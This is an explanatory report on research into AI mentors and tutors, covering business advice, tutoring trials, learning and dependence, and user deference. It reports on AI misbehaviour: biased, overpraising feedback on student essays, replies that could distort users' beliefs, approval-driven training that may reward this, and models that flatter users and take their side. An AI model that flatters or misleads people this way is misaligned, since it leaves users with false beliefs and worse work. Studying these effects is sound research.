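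Top-voted replies are a stronger comparison than average ones, but forum readers vote for what they enjoy as well as for what works. Length may also have mattered, as it did when instructors rated comments on essays. In a sample of 25 posts, GPT-4o's replies averaged 191 words and the top-voted comments 113. Kumar and colleagues then had an AI make small improvements to the human comments, which lengthened them to an average of 317 words. In a new test, 49 judges were most likely to rank these comments best overall, ahead of improved versions of GPT-4o's replies. For long-term benefit, however, the judges preferred the improved GPT-4o replies.

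The study shows that AI can write advice that sounds better to experienced judges than a forum's favourite reply, but nobody tried the advice, and none of the judges had the problem they were reading about. A forum reply may also have advantages the judges couldn't see, such as an author who once had the same problem and will answer follow-up questions.

### When people like a coach that doesn't help them more

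In a trial of the exercise app Bloom, people preferred the version with a language-model coach, but it didn't clearly make them more active than the version without one. People with the coach spent five times as long in the app, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026). They were also more satisfied and developed a more positive attitude to exercise. But *Bloom* (2025) reports that both groups became much more active. The share who got the recommended 150 minutes of exercise a week rose from 31% to 74% with the coach and from 41% to 71% without it. The increase in daily steps was about 700 smaller with the coach, a difference that could easily be chance in a trial with 54 people.

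Four weeks may be too short for a better attitude to lead to more exercise, and a trial this small could have missed a moderate benefit. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026) cites a review of 19 trials in which simpler chatbots, without modern language models, added an average of 735 steps a day. Bloom's basic version already included effective planning and tracking tools, so the conversation could show a benefit only by improving on them.

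How much people like an AI's help also depends on whether they wanted it. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with a human stranger or an AI, then randomly assigned them to one or the other. After five minutes, only those who had preferred the AI rated its support as better than a human's. People who turn to a chatbot because they have nobody else to ask may therefore value it less than the enthusiasts who volunteer for trials.

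Using the AI still made people more willing to choose AI in future, even those who had asked for a human. In a separate 28-day study with 981 people, daily conversations with an AI shifted preferences towards AI and away from humans, but only when the conversations were about personal matters. That could be good for someone with no one to confide in. But the warehouse worker would lose out if she stopped looking for a planner to talk to, since a planner could also tell her about a vacancy.

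## Do the people with least access to experts gain the most?

The evidence so far suggests that people with the least access to experts usually don't gain the most. In a Kenyan trial, struggling business owners did worse with an AI adviser than without one, while successful owners may have done better. In school trials of AI tutors, either stronger students gained most or starting level made no clear difference. Weaker performers have gained most in a few cases, mainly where the AI helped with one narrow task.

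Having access to an AI mentor doesn't guarantee that people will use it or benefit from it. The warehouse worker has access as soon as she opens a free account. She uses the mentor when she brings it a real problem and keeps going after the first reply. She benefits if her letter, skills or job end up better than they would have been otherwise. The number of accounts is therefore a poor measure of who gains. LA School Report, an education news site, describes a tutoring programme that expected students to spend two 30-minute sessions a week with an AI tutor. They averaged about two minutes a week in one school district and five in another.

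Most trials also group people by how well they were already doing, not by whether they had an expert to ask. The two are related, but a shopkeeper may struggle despite having a successful uncle who could advise her, or do well after teaching herself. The trials are therefore only indirect evidence about people without mentors.

### Business advice in Kenya

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports the trial closest to everyday mentoring, which began in 2023. The researchers randomly assigned 640 Kenyan small-business owners to get either a standard business guide or access to an AI business adviser, built on GPT-4, that they could message over WhatsApp. The owners brought their own problems, and the researchers tracked their revenues and profits over five months.

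The final results appeared in *Management Science* as *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*. On average, the AI adviser had no detectable effect. But owners whose businesses had been doing badly at the start did nearly 10% worse because of it, while those who had been doing well may have done over 15% better. The difference between the two effects was more than 0.20 standard deviations. In an earlier draft, Otis and colleagues put the weaker owners' loss at about 8%.

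The average effect can be small even when the effects on individual owners are large. For example, suppose half the owners run a shop like the weaker one below and half run one like the stronger one.

| Shop | Monthly profit without the AI (shillings) | Monthly profit with the AI (shillings) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 10,000 | 9,000 | −10% |
| Stronger | 30,000 | 34,500 | +15% |

The average change is (−10 + 15) ÷ 2, or 2.5%. Small shops' profits vary so much from month to month that a trial with 640 owners could easily miss a change of that size. Someone who saw only the average would conclude that the AI did almost nothing, although the gap between the two shops grew from 20,000 to 25,500 shillings. The shops' combined profit rose by almost 9%, because the stronger shop is bigger. A development agency that looked only at total income would call the scheme a success, even though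 the poorer owner now earns less.

Otis and colleagues looked for the cause of the gap. Weaker and stronger owners seemed to differ in which advice they carried out, not in what they asked or what advice they received. The AI Institute at Harvard Business School says that if an AI offers five ideas and we pick the wrong one, we may be no better off than without it.

Suppose a shopkeeper asks how to attract more customers. The AI suggests lower prices, advertising, earlier opening, home delivery and stocking something the neighbours don't sell. All five are reasonable, but she buys soap for 80 shillings a bar and sells it for 100. If she cuts the price by 10%, her profit on each bar falls from 20 shillings to 10, and she has to sell twice as many to earn the same amount. An owner who knows her margins would see this and try another idea. A mentor who had visited the shop might have told her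 which idea to try, but the AI left that choice to her.

This explanation is less certain than the result. The researchers randomly assigned the adviser, but owners chose which advice to follow, so the researchers inferred the cause of the gap by ruling out other causes. GPT-4 is also long out of date. A newer model might prompt owners for their margins before recommending a price cut, but that would help only if they kept good enough records to answer.

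### Three trials of AI tutors

Tutoring is narrower than mentoring, but tutoring trials have the most detailed evidence on who uses AI guidance and who gains from it, because schools can test every student and record every message. Three tutoring trials reported in 2026 had very different results.

| Place | Students | What the AI group received | Effect of being offered the AI | Who gained or lost most |
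|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone | 1,763 junior secondary pupils | Gemini in half of their maths lessons for eight weeks | 0.26 standard deviations higher in maths | Stronger pupils gained more |
| Tennessee | Pupils behind in maths at 18 middle schools | Online practice with an AI tutor, over two years | 0.06 to 0.08 higher per school year | No clear difference by starting score |
| University of Maryland | 2,379 undergraduates | A chatbot linked to their course materials | Grades 0.37 lower, among sections of the same course | First-generation students lost more |

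Google & Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports the trial in Sierra Leone. The researchers randomly chose half the maths classes in each of 12 schools to use a mode of Gemini, Google's chatbot, that mostly asks guiding questions. Teachers planned the lessons, pupils worked with Gemini in pairs, and the class then discussed what they had learned. The overall gain would move a pupil from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile.

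Pupils who started out better at maths gained more. The researchers estimated that a pupil one standard deviation above average gained about 0.45 standard deviations, an average pupil 0.25 and a pupil one standard deviation below average only 0.06. Only the older year group benefited. Grade 8 pupils with Gemini did about 0.35 standard deviations better than those without it, while grade 7 pupils with Gemini did slightly worse than those without. Only 16 of the 48 classes were in grade 7, so the difference between the year groups may not hold elsewhere.

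Google & Fab AI acknowledge that new educational technology often widens gaps, and suspect that low motivation, poor reading and unfamiliarity with computers hold weaker pupils back. Reading ability made no detectable difference in this trial, perhaps because a weak reader could rely on a partner. Every pupil also had a teacher who chose the task and went over it afterwards, but the warehouse worker has neither a partner nor a teacher.

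Most pupils in a Tennessee trial seldom used the AI tutor they were given. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) studied Khanmigo, a tutor from the online-learning charity Khan Academy that gives hints instead of answers. Pupils who were behind in maths already attended daily remedial sessions, and the researchers randomly chose which year groups in each school would spend those sessions practising on Khan Academy with Khanmigo. The other year groups had their usual sessions, which in 14 of the 18 schools also included practice software.

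Although 96% of pupils tried Khanmigo, the typical pupil sent it a message on only a third of the days they practised, and in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. About 39% of messages were bare answers to Khanmigo's questions, and 24% were clicks on suggested prompts. Only 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. In January 2026, Khan Academy made the chat window open automatically, but pupils didn't send noticeably more messages.

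Oreopoulos and Low found that the maths gains were about what they would expect from the same practice without an AI tutor. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan Academy founder Sal Khan stresses a larger estimate from the same trial, a gain of 0.14 standard deviations from a full year of active participation. But participation here means staying in the remedial sessions, which pupils left when their scores improved, rather than talking to the tutor. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat, an education news site, that the tutor is ready for a keen student who wants to use it well, but most students don't use it that way.

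The Maryland result looks the most alarming but is the hardest to interpret. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues randomly chose half of 30 instructors to add a GPT-4o assistant to their course websites. Across all courses, grades were 0.29 standard deviations lower with the assistant, but the difference was not statistically significant at the usual threshold. The gap was larger and the evidence clearer where the researchers could compare sections of the same course. Students in the AI group also participated much less in online activities such as quizzes and discussions.

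Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, reports that only about 15% of students with access ever used the assistant, and about 40% of those had a single session. If the assistant had harmed only the students who used it, each of them would have had to lose about 1.9 standard deviations (0.29 ÷ 0.15) to lower the overall average by 0.29. That would take a student from the middle of the class to the bottom 3%, which isn't believable when many of them used the chatbot only once. Something else must explain most of the gap. Instructors may have run their courses differently after getting the assistant, or the 15 instructors who got it may have differed from the other 15 by chance.

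The pattern of use at Maryland was more encouraging than the grades. Liu and colleagues found that Hispanic students were more likely than white students to use the assistant, and that students with the lowest school grades generally used it more than those with higher grades. So the assistant did reach students who might have needed help most. But students rarely asked for the kind of help a mentor gives. About 74% of requests were for information, explanations or solutions, and only 0.7% were for feedback on the student's own work.

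Of the groups in these trials, students whose parents hadn't been to university probably most resemble people without access to guidance, since nobody at home has experience of university. Their estimated losses were more than twice those of other students. But students used the assistant very little, so this is weak evidence that its advice harmed them.

*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports a larger trial, with 7,200 students over three semesters. Instructors built their own AI tools based on what they knew about their classes, and students learned more, though they were no more engaged or satisfied. The Maryland instructors could also have adapted their assistant, but only two ended the term with it set to guide students instead of answering them directly. People who use a chatbot on their own have no instructor to design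 it for them, so they depend on its default settings.

### When do weaker performers gain more?

AI has sometimes helped beginners most. In *Tutor CoPilot*, Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) tested a system that suggests replies to human tutors while they teach. They argue that pupils in poorer communities are the most likely to have inexperienced tutors, and that training every tutor with an expert costs too much. According to Oreopoulos and Low, the system raised the share of pupils who mastered a topic by four percentage points, with the largest gains among pupils of the least experienced tutors. In the patent lawyers' trial, junior lawyers' drafts also improved most, but in the cover-letter experiments people gained about equally whatever their starting skill.

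The results probably differ from those in Kenya because tutors and shopkeepers face different kinds of decisions. A tutor using the system has to choose one reply to one mistake. If the suggestion is good, a beginner who copies it will do nearly as well as an expert, while the expert has little room to improve. A shopkeeper with five suggestions also needs to know which one suits her shop, and a beginner can't learn that from the list.

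That doesn't explain every result. FutureEd, an education think tank, describes a randomised trial that gave teachers an AI assistant, which can help with tasks such as planning lessons and writing materials. Their students became less motivated, especially where the teachers had been weaker before the trial. These weaker teachers' students also scored lower in final exams. Alp Sungu, who led the research, suggests that teachers were delegating work to the AI that they should have done themselves. A tutor who reads a suggested reply still has to respond to the pupil, but a teacher can hand out a finished worksheet without thinking much about it.

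### The same essay, different feedback

Even people who use an AI the same amount may not get equally useful help. In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) gave four models 600 persuasive essays by American eighth-graders and asked for comments to help the writers revise. Half the essays were about compulsory community service, and half argued that a face-like shape on Mars was a natural landform. They then repeated the request with one added sentence about the writer, such as "The student is Black / African American" or "The student has a learning disability designation". The essays stayed the same, so any consistent change in the comments came from the description.

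The researchers counted which words became more or less common with each description. The examples below come from their lists of the 20 most distinctive words.

| Described as | Compared with | More common in comments | Less common in comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | White | great, excellent, powerful | evidence, specific, unclear |
| Hispanic | White | English, vocabulary, family | evidence, argument, reasoning |
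| Female | Male | love, wonderful, empathy | specific, explain, data |
| English learner | No description | spelling, tense, mistake | evidence, argument, reasoning |
| Having a learning disability | No description | great, easier, simpler | reasoning, analysis, vague |
| Low-achieving | High-achieving | error, spelling, unclear | compelling, potential, exploring |

Some comments were plain stereotypes. GPT-4o told one student described as Asian to capitalise "I" in order "to show self-respect and attention to detail". White students were more often told to cut personal opinion and add evidence, which is sound advice for anyone writing a persuasive essay. Tan and colleagues conclude that students described as Black, Hispanic, Asian, female, unmotivated or learning-disabled got more praise and less constructive criticism than their counterparts. With low achievers, the models instead corrected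 errors bluntly and seldom invited the students to develop an idea.

To see why praise without criticism shortchanges a learner, suppose the warehouse worker gets one of these two comments on her cover letter:

> Your experience is powerful, and your sense of responsibility really shines through!

> You planned the loading schedule, but you don't say how many lorries it covered or whether they left on time. Add both.

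With the second comment, she can improve the letter, and she learns that employers want to know the size and result of what she did. The first comment gives her nothing to change. She may also think the letter is finished and blame her background or her luck when the employer rejects it. She can't tell that anything is missing, because she never sees the comment another applicant would have received.

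The effects were large relative to how often the words normally appeared. When the prompt described the writer as an English learner, that group's distinctive words rose from 4.9% to 8.7% of the words counted, and for Black students they rose from 1.0% to 2.9%. These increases are partly a result of the method, since the researchers chose words that were more common in those comments, but that alone wouldn't explain such clear themes. When the prompt gave only a name, such as Lakisha or Juan, the effects were smaller and less consistent.

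The study tested GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and two versions of Meta's Llama, which are all now old, and newer models may behave differently. It measured the wording of the feedback and didn't test whether students' revisions suffered. Some of the adjustments may even be welcome, such as simpler wording for a student who finds long sentences hard. But the result matters for people who follow the usual advice to tell a chatbot about themselves. Someone who mentions that English is her second language may get corrections to her verbs when the real problem is her argument. Switching to a human wouldn't necessarily solve this. Tan and colleagues cite research showing that teachers, especially white teachers, also overpraise minority students' work and hold back criticism.

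### Language and cost

AI can also speak to people in a language their teachers may not know. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes Goblins, an AI maths tutor that 6,000 middle-school pupils in Arizona could use in 2025–26. Pupils could talk aloud to a cartoon version of their own teacher in English, Spanish or six other languages. Half of them solved at least two problems a week, and the tutor seemed to reach some pupils who are often hard to engage, including English learners and those with disabilities. Jing Liu, who also led the Maryland trial, thinks talking aloud and seeing a familiar face made pupils want to use it.

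Pupils who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher in maths than similar pupils who did less. Pupils were not randomly assigned, so those who did more may have been more motivated to begin with. Only 6% used Goblins for half an hour a week or more, a common recommendation for educational software. The study supports the idea that offering speech and home languages widens use, but it does not yet show that more pupils benefit as a result.

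Oreopoulos and Low put the cost of Khan Academy with Khanmigo at about $15 per student per year. Intensive human tutoring costs several thousand dollars and produces gains of 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations, compared with 0.06 to 0.08 for being offered the software. The software looks far better per dollar, but the $15 excludes what schools were already paying the staff who supervised the sessions, and it probably paid mostly for practice rather than coaching.

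The other costs are hardest for the poorest people to meet. In Sierra Leone, two pupils usually shared each tablet or computer, and a staff member at every school charged the devices and fixed technical problems. Pupils there also used Gemini's Pro model. Chatbot companies commonly reserve their strongest models, or generous use of them, for paying customers, so someone on a free account may get worse advice than pupils in the trial did. The Kenyan researchers avoided part of the problem by putting their adviser on WhatsApp, which works on an ordinary smartphone.

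### Is an imperfect adviser better than none?

Supporters of AI mentors can reply that critics should compare the AI with no adviser at all, because the warehouse worker has no planner to ask. A chatbot that is usually right may be the best adviser she can get. Some users say they turn to AI because they can't afford a professional.

AI tutors can do well compared with human tutors. *StudentBench* (2026) randomly assigned students preparing for the GRE, an American test for graduate-school applicants, to an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutor, and found equivalent gains from AI and human tutoring. Stanford SCALE's *Research Notes* describes a British trial in which pupils who were stuck on a maths problem got help from an AI, a human tutor or fixed hints. They succeeded on later problems 66% of the time after help from the AI, 61% after help from a human and 56% after hints. However, a human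 tutor checked the AI's messages before pupils saw them, a safeguard that people without access to an expert lack.

The Kenyan trial comes close to comparing the AI with no adviser, since the owners without the AI had only a standard guide. Among struggling owners, those with only the guide did better than those with the AI. A shopkeeper with no adviser goes on selling soap at 100 shillings, which at least keeps her in business. Advice could help her succeed or make her lose money, and she may not be able to tell good advice from bad.

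Few people have no help at all, so comparing an AI with no adviser leaves out the help it might replace. Employed adults who filled in a written questionnaire made about as much progress on their goals as those coached by Leon. The warehouse worker could read a library book on job applications or ask a forum. Getting advice from an AI may also change how much she seeks from people. At Maryland, students who used the assistant were more likely than others in the same classes to report asking their instructors fewer questions, though the two groups may have differed in other ways.

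The reply also concerns whether people end up better off than before, which is separate from whether they catch up. In Sierra Leone, the weaker pupils gained a little or nothing while the stronger ones gained a lot. That is still progress if the aim is for more children to understand fractions. But if the pupils later compete for the same college places, the weaker ones may be worse off than if nobody had used Gemini.

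Whether an individual benefits depends largely on how much harm a mistake would do and whether she would notice it in time. If a chatbot suggests an awkward sentence for a warehouse worker's cover letter, she can delete it, and an imperfect adviser is probably better than none. If it encourages her to resign before she has another job, she may not realize the advice was bad until she has lost her wages.

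## Does help from an AI leave people less able to manage without it?

Help from an AI can leave people less able to manage alone, mainly when it does the part of a task that would have taught them something. In two trials, school students and software developers who could use a chatbot did worse on a later test than people who had worked without one. In a third, undergraduates who could use ChatGPT to study a new subject knew more about it than those who couldn't, even a week later. Researchers know much less about whether AI weakens skills people already have, or how often people let it make decisions they would rather have made themselves.

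### Three kinds of dependence

People who warn about dependence may have any of three problems in mind, and each needs different evidence.

| Problem | How it might affect the warehouse worker | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| A skill not learned | A chatbot writes all her applications, so she never learns to write one | Learners who practise with AI do worse on an unaided test than learners assigned by chance to practise without it |
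| A skill lost | She used to plan the loading schedule herself, but after a year of leaving it to an AI she no longer can | Over months, people who had the skill get worse at it than similar people who don't use AI |
| Judgement handed over | She asks a chatbot whether to resign and does what it says, without working out what she wants | People let an AI settle questions that depend on their own values, and make choices they wouldn't endorse on reflection |

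These problems don't always occur together. A retired planner may let an AI write his letters without losing anything he needs, and an excellent writer may let a chatbot decide whether she should leave her husband.

Heavy use of AI doesn't prove that people are less able to manage without it. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, notes that usage records show which tasks people bring to an AI, but not whether they could do those tasks alone. Experiments can measure this, but only for narrow groups and settings. Fan proposes combining the two methods by testing people who agree to share their records and varying whether their AI gives answers, hints, feedback or marks.

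### When the AI does the practice

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial with nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey. In autumn 2023, about fifty classes each had four 90-minute maths sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised on exercises, and then they took a closed-book exam in which every question resembled one of the exercises. Some classes practised with only their books and notes. Others also had either a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT or a tutor that gave hints. Both ran on GPT-4 and differed only in their written instructions.

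In one exercise, students had to find the line through the point (−2, 3) that is parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. If a student asked for the answer, the ordinary chatbot would usually give one. The tutor's instructions included the correct answer, 2x − 3y + 13 = 0, but barred it from ever giving the student the full solution. It would ask to see the student's work, and might then ask what the student knew about the slopes of parallel lines.

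| How students practised | Practice mark (out of 100) | Exam mark without help (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28 | 32 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 42 | 27 |
| Hint-giving tutor | 65 | 32 |

The ordinary chatbot raised practice marks by almost half but lowered exam marks by 17%, or about five points. The tutor, which gave hints, more than doubled practice marks, but its students did about as well in the exam as those who had practised with a textbook. The hints therefore largely prevented the harm, but students learned no more from the tutor than from a textbook.

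The ordinary chatbot also gave the right answer only about half the time when the researchers sent it the students' most common message, "What is the answer?" In an earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, they checked whether its mistakes had misled students. Students got lower practice marks on problems where the chatbot often reasoned wrongly, but the researchers found no sign of extra harm on the matching exam questions. Arithmetic errors lowered practice marks about as much as reasoning errors, although they should have been easier for students to catch. Both findings suggest that students were copying answers without reading them closely. A more accurate chatbot would not solve that problem, and might make copying more tempting.

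Students also misjudged the effect. Those with the ordinary chatbot didn't think they had learned less, and those with the tutor thought they had done better in the exam when they hadn't. Someone who practises at home and never takes an exam has even less chance of noticing such a mistake.

Adults learning a skill for work can have the same problem. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes a randomised trial that Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, ran with 52 mostly junior software developers. The developers built two features using an unfamiliar library, a collection of ready-made code. Some had an AI assistant that could write the correct code on request, and the others worked without one. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

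The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67% (d = 0.74). The AI group's average was therefore 17 percentage points lower, or about a quarter lower, not 17% lower as Anthropic describes it. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The largest gap was on questions about finding errors in code. Developers without AI had made more errors and had to fix them alone, which may be how they learned. The result is a concern for employers because people who rely on AI to write code still need to notice when it is wrong.

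Scores in the AI group varied widely with how people used the assistant.

| What developers did with the AI | Developers | Average quiz score | Average time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to check they understood | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |
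| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Began with a question or two, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Relied on it to find and fix errors | 4 | 24% | 31 |

The 12 developers who used the AI to understand the code averaged about 69% on the quiz, close to the score of those without AI. The other 12 averaged about 33%. These groups are small, and developers chose how to use the assistant, so the ones who asked about concepts may already have been better programmers. The quiz also came straight after the task, so the trial doesn't show what anyone remembered a month later.

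### Students who learned more with AI

In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes found the opposite effect. They gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States up to 35 minutes to study blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay about it. They randomly chose which students could use AI. Everyone then took a short test without AI, and nearly all returned about a week later to take another test and write another essay, again without AI.

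On the first test, students without AI answered 56% of the questions correctly, and those with AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher (0.27 standard deviations). A week later both groups had forgotten some material, but the AI group still led by 5.1 points (again 0.27 standard deviations, because scores on the second test were less spread out). Students in the AI group were more likely to break the rules during the first test, which Contractor and Reyes estimate could explain up to a third of their lead on that test.

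About two thirds of the students who were allowed to use AI did so. The researchers used a language model to sort these students' conversations by whether the AI had worked with the student or done the work for them. The table shows each group's lead over students without AI, in standard deviations.

| How students used the AI | Test, same day | Test, a week later | Essay, same day | Essay, a week later |
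|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked with it, mostly asking for explanations | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| Had it do the work | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.54 | 0.02 |

Students who had the AI do the work handed in much better essays on the first day, but that advantage disappeared when they had to write alone. Those who asked for explanations seem to have kept more of what they gained. But none of the table's figures from a week later is statistically significant at the usual threshold, so the difference between the two groups may be due to chance. Even the students who had the AI do the work did not end up behind those without AI, whereas the Turkish students who used the ordinary chatbot did.

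### What is left for the learner to do?

The results may differ because the AI left learners different work to do. In the Turkish maths classes, students were supposed to learn by solving the exercises, and the ordinary chatbot could solve all of them. At Middlebury, a chatbot could write the essay, but the tests asked about the subject, so students still had to take in what they read. Those with AI spent a smaller share of their time writing and a larger share reading and searching, so the AI mostly saved them work that the tests didn't measure.

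The cover-letter experiments also fit this account. People put in less effort when they used the AI, but its good examples more than made up for that. They still had to apply what they had seen to a new letter.

Contractor and Reyes also compared their result with 22 estimates from 13 other randomised experiments. On average, AI improved learning by 0.18 standard deviations. It often reduced learning where it could do the practice for the learner, and often improved learning where it was designed to act as a coach. So AI doesn't generally harm learning, though an average across such different systems is a poor guide to any one of them.

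Most of the evidence for this explanation comes from comparing people who chose how to use the AI. The Turkish trial is stronger evidence because the researchers decided which classes got hints. However, its tutor also had the correct solutions and teachers' notes on common mistakes, so refusing to give answers may not explain the whole difference. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* similarly found that AI-supported mentoring can help disadvantaged students manage their own learning if the AI is not allowed to supply answers. But a rule against answers helps only people who keep working, and most of the Tennessee pupils seldom asked their hint-giving tutor anything.

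The effect on the warehouse worker depends on which part of her interview preparation she hands over to a chatbot. If it lists the questions an interviewer might ask, she still has to practise answering them. If it also writes her answers, she may read them through, feel prepared and then struggle when the interviewer words a question differently.

### Do people lose skills they already have?

It is harder to show that people have lost a skill than that they never learned it, because researchers have to find people who had the skill and follow them long enough to see it decline. Even before chatbots, the US Federal Aviation Administration advised pilots to limit their use of autopilot so that they could still fly safely if it failed. A 2025 study of endoscopists, doctors who examine the inside of the body with a camera, found signs that their skill had declined after they began using AI routinely.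 The study was observational, so something else that changed over the same period may explain the decline.

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) report three randomised experiments on skills that most adults learned at school in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. Participants worked on fractions or reading questions, either alone or with GPT-5 in a sidebar. In the fractions experiments, GPT-5 had the solutions in advance. After about ten minutes, the researchers removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more questions. Participants could skip any question without penalty.

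| Task | People | Correct (AI group against the other) | Skipped (AI group against the other) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 307 | 57% against 73% | 20% against 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% against 77% | 10% against 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% against 89% | 8% against 1% |

The first experiment exaggerated the harm. To exclude people who couldn't do fractions, the researchers dropped anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people in the AI group could have the AI solve those problems for them. Together with an attention check, this rule removed 25% of the group without AI and only 3% of the group with it, so more of the weakest participants stayed in the AI group. In the second experiment, the researchers screened participants with a test before anyone used the AI. The gap in correct answers shrank from 16 points to six, and the difference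 in skipping was no longer significant.

Ten minutes with a chatbot can't erase someone's knowledge of fractions. Liu and colleagues suggest that people had become used to instant answers, so working alone felt harder. The group without AI had also just had more practice. Participants earned nothing extra for correct answers, so they had little reason to try hard once the help disappeared. The experiments show an immediate drop in performance and, in two of the three, a clear drop in persistence. They don't show whether either drop would last until the next day or grow with months of use.

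*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna and colleagues, 2025) has had more publicity than any of these trials. The researchers recorded the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with neither, and found the weakest connections between brain regions in the ChatGPT group. The sample was small, and only 18 people took part in the final session, when the researchers switched who had ChatGPT. A writer's brain might well be less active while software does some of the writing, but that doesn't show that the person has become worse at writing or thinking.

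### Do people let an AI decide for them?

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of surrendered judgement in about 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for users who left personal decisions or moral judgements to the AI, and for replies that could give users false beliefs. They also checked for users who seemed unable to cope without the AI. One model filtered out conversations where these concerns were barely relevant, such as purely technical ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest as showing no, mild, moderate or severe signs. Anthropic, where two of the researchers worked, published approximate rates.

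| Sign in the conversation | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user leaves personal decisions or actions to the AI | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |
| The user leaves moral judgements to the AI | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| The AI's replies could distort the user's beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |

The mild cases are not very worrying. They include people who ask "should I send this now?" but make the decision themselves, as people do with mentors and friends. In moderate cases, users regularly left some important decisions to the AI, and in severe cases they did so in many parts of their lives. Severe cases are rare, but at a rate of 1 in 6,000, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have almost 17,000 of them daily.

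About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe signs of at least one of these three problems, compared with under 1% of those about education and careers. Some users treated Claude as an authority over them, most often as an expert, adviser or mentor, with titles such as "Sensei".

Users asked Claude what to do or say, usually without any pressure from it, and often accepted its complete scripts unchanged. In about 50 conversations, users had sent partners, former partners or relatives messages that Claude had written or coached them on. Many regretted it immediately, and some said, "It wasn't me."

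Sharma and colleagues also analysed a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with moderate or severe signs got more approval than average. Approval fell below average when users seemed to have acted on the AI's moral judgements or scripts, partly because the researchers often identified these cases from expressions of regret. People who appeared to have adopted false beliefs still rated their conversations highly. Training an AI to earn approval could therefore encourage some of this behaviour, and the next section describes a similar problem with flattery.

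The researchers saw each conversation on its own. A user who asks Claude whether to leave her husband may have talked to her sister and a counsellor for months, or she may have asked no one else. Users may also come to regret a decision long after the conversation, or never tell Claude that they regret it. The study is good evidence that some people ask an AI to decide for them, but it can't show how many of them have become worse at deciding.

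### When is it acceptable to rely on an AI?

People also depend on human mentors, and few of us think a beginner should refuse a planner's advice to protect her independence. Sharma and colleagues agree that deferring to others, as children do to parents and patients do to doctors, isn't harmful in itself. They also argue that losing a skill may not matter, as when a sailor with satellite navigation forgets how to steer by the stars.

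A good mentor watches for dependence. Liu and colleagues imagine a student who keeps asking a mentor to solve coding problems, until the mentor stops and talks to the student about learning. Even a less thoughtful mentor has other work and will eventually tire of the questions. A chatbot usually answers the fiftieth request as readily as the first. People can tell it to give only hints, but they can still get the full answer by sending another message. Liu and colleagues doubt that such measures will do much while AI makes it so easy to hand over the work.

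Human help can create dependence too. An editor who returns a rewritten letter leaves the writer as little to do as a chatbot does. In the cover-letter experiments, people who had practised with AI later wrote at least as well alone as those who had worked with an editor. Anthropic lists how AI help differs from human help in learning to code as an open question. The trials here mostly compare AI with no help, so they don't show that AI creates more dependence than a person who gave the same answers.

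Whether it is acceptable to rely on an AI depends partly on whether the AI will be available when it is needed. The warehouse worker can use a chatbot for every letter she writes, so it may not matter much if her own letters stay mediocre, but she can't consult one during her interview.

She also needs to tell when the help is bad. If she becomes a planner and an AI draws up the loading schedule, she will still have to notice if it puts the first delivery behind everything else in the lorry. Noticing that takes some of the skill she has handed over, just as the developers needed to understand code they hadn't written. A beginner therefore has more reason than an expert to do the work herself for a while, even if the AI does it better.

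When a decision depends on her values, a wrong answer may not look wrong. An AI can tell her what planners earn, or ask what she would do if the new job fell through. But if it tells her to resign, it has to assume how much a steady wage matters to her compared with work she might enjoy. A human mentor could assume wrongly too. Her best protection is to decide how much the wage and the work matter to her before she asks whether to resign.

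## Does an AI mentor tell people the truth about their work?

AI mentors rarely overpraise an answer to a chemistry or economics question, but they often overpraise work that takes judgement to assess, such as a moral argument. They also tend to take the user's side in disputes, and they do so more often when the user pushes back. Developers have reduced the problem in some newer models but haven't removed it. Asking for harsh criticism changes the tone of the reply but probably doesn't make it much more accurate.

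### Why do models flatter people?

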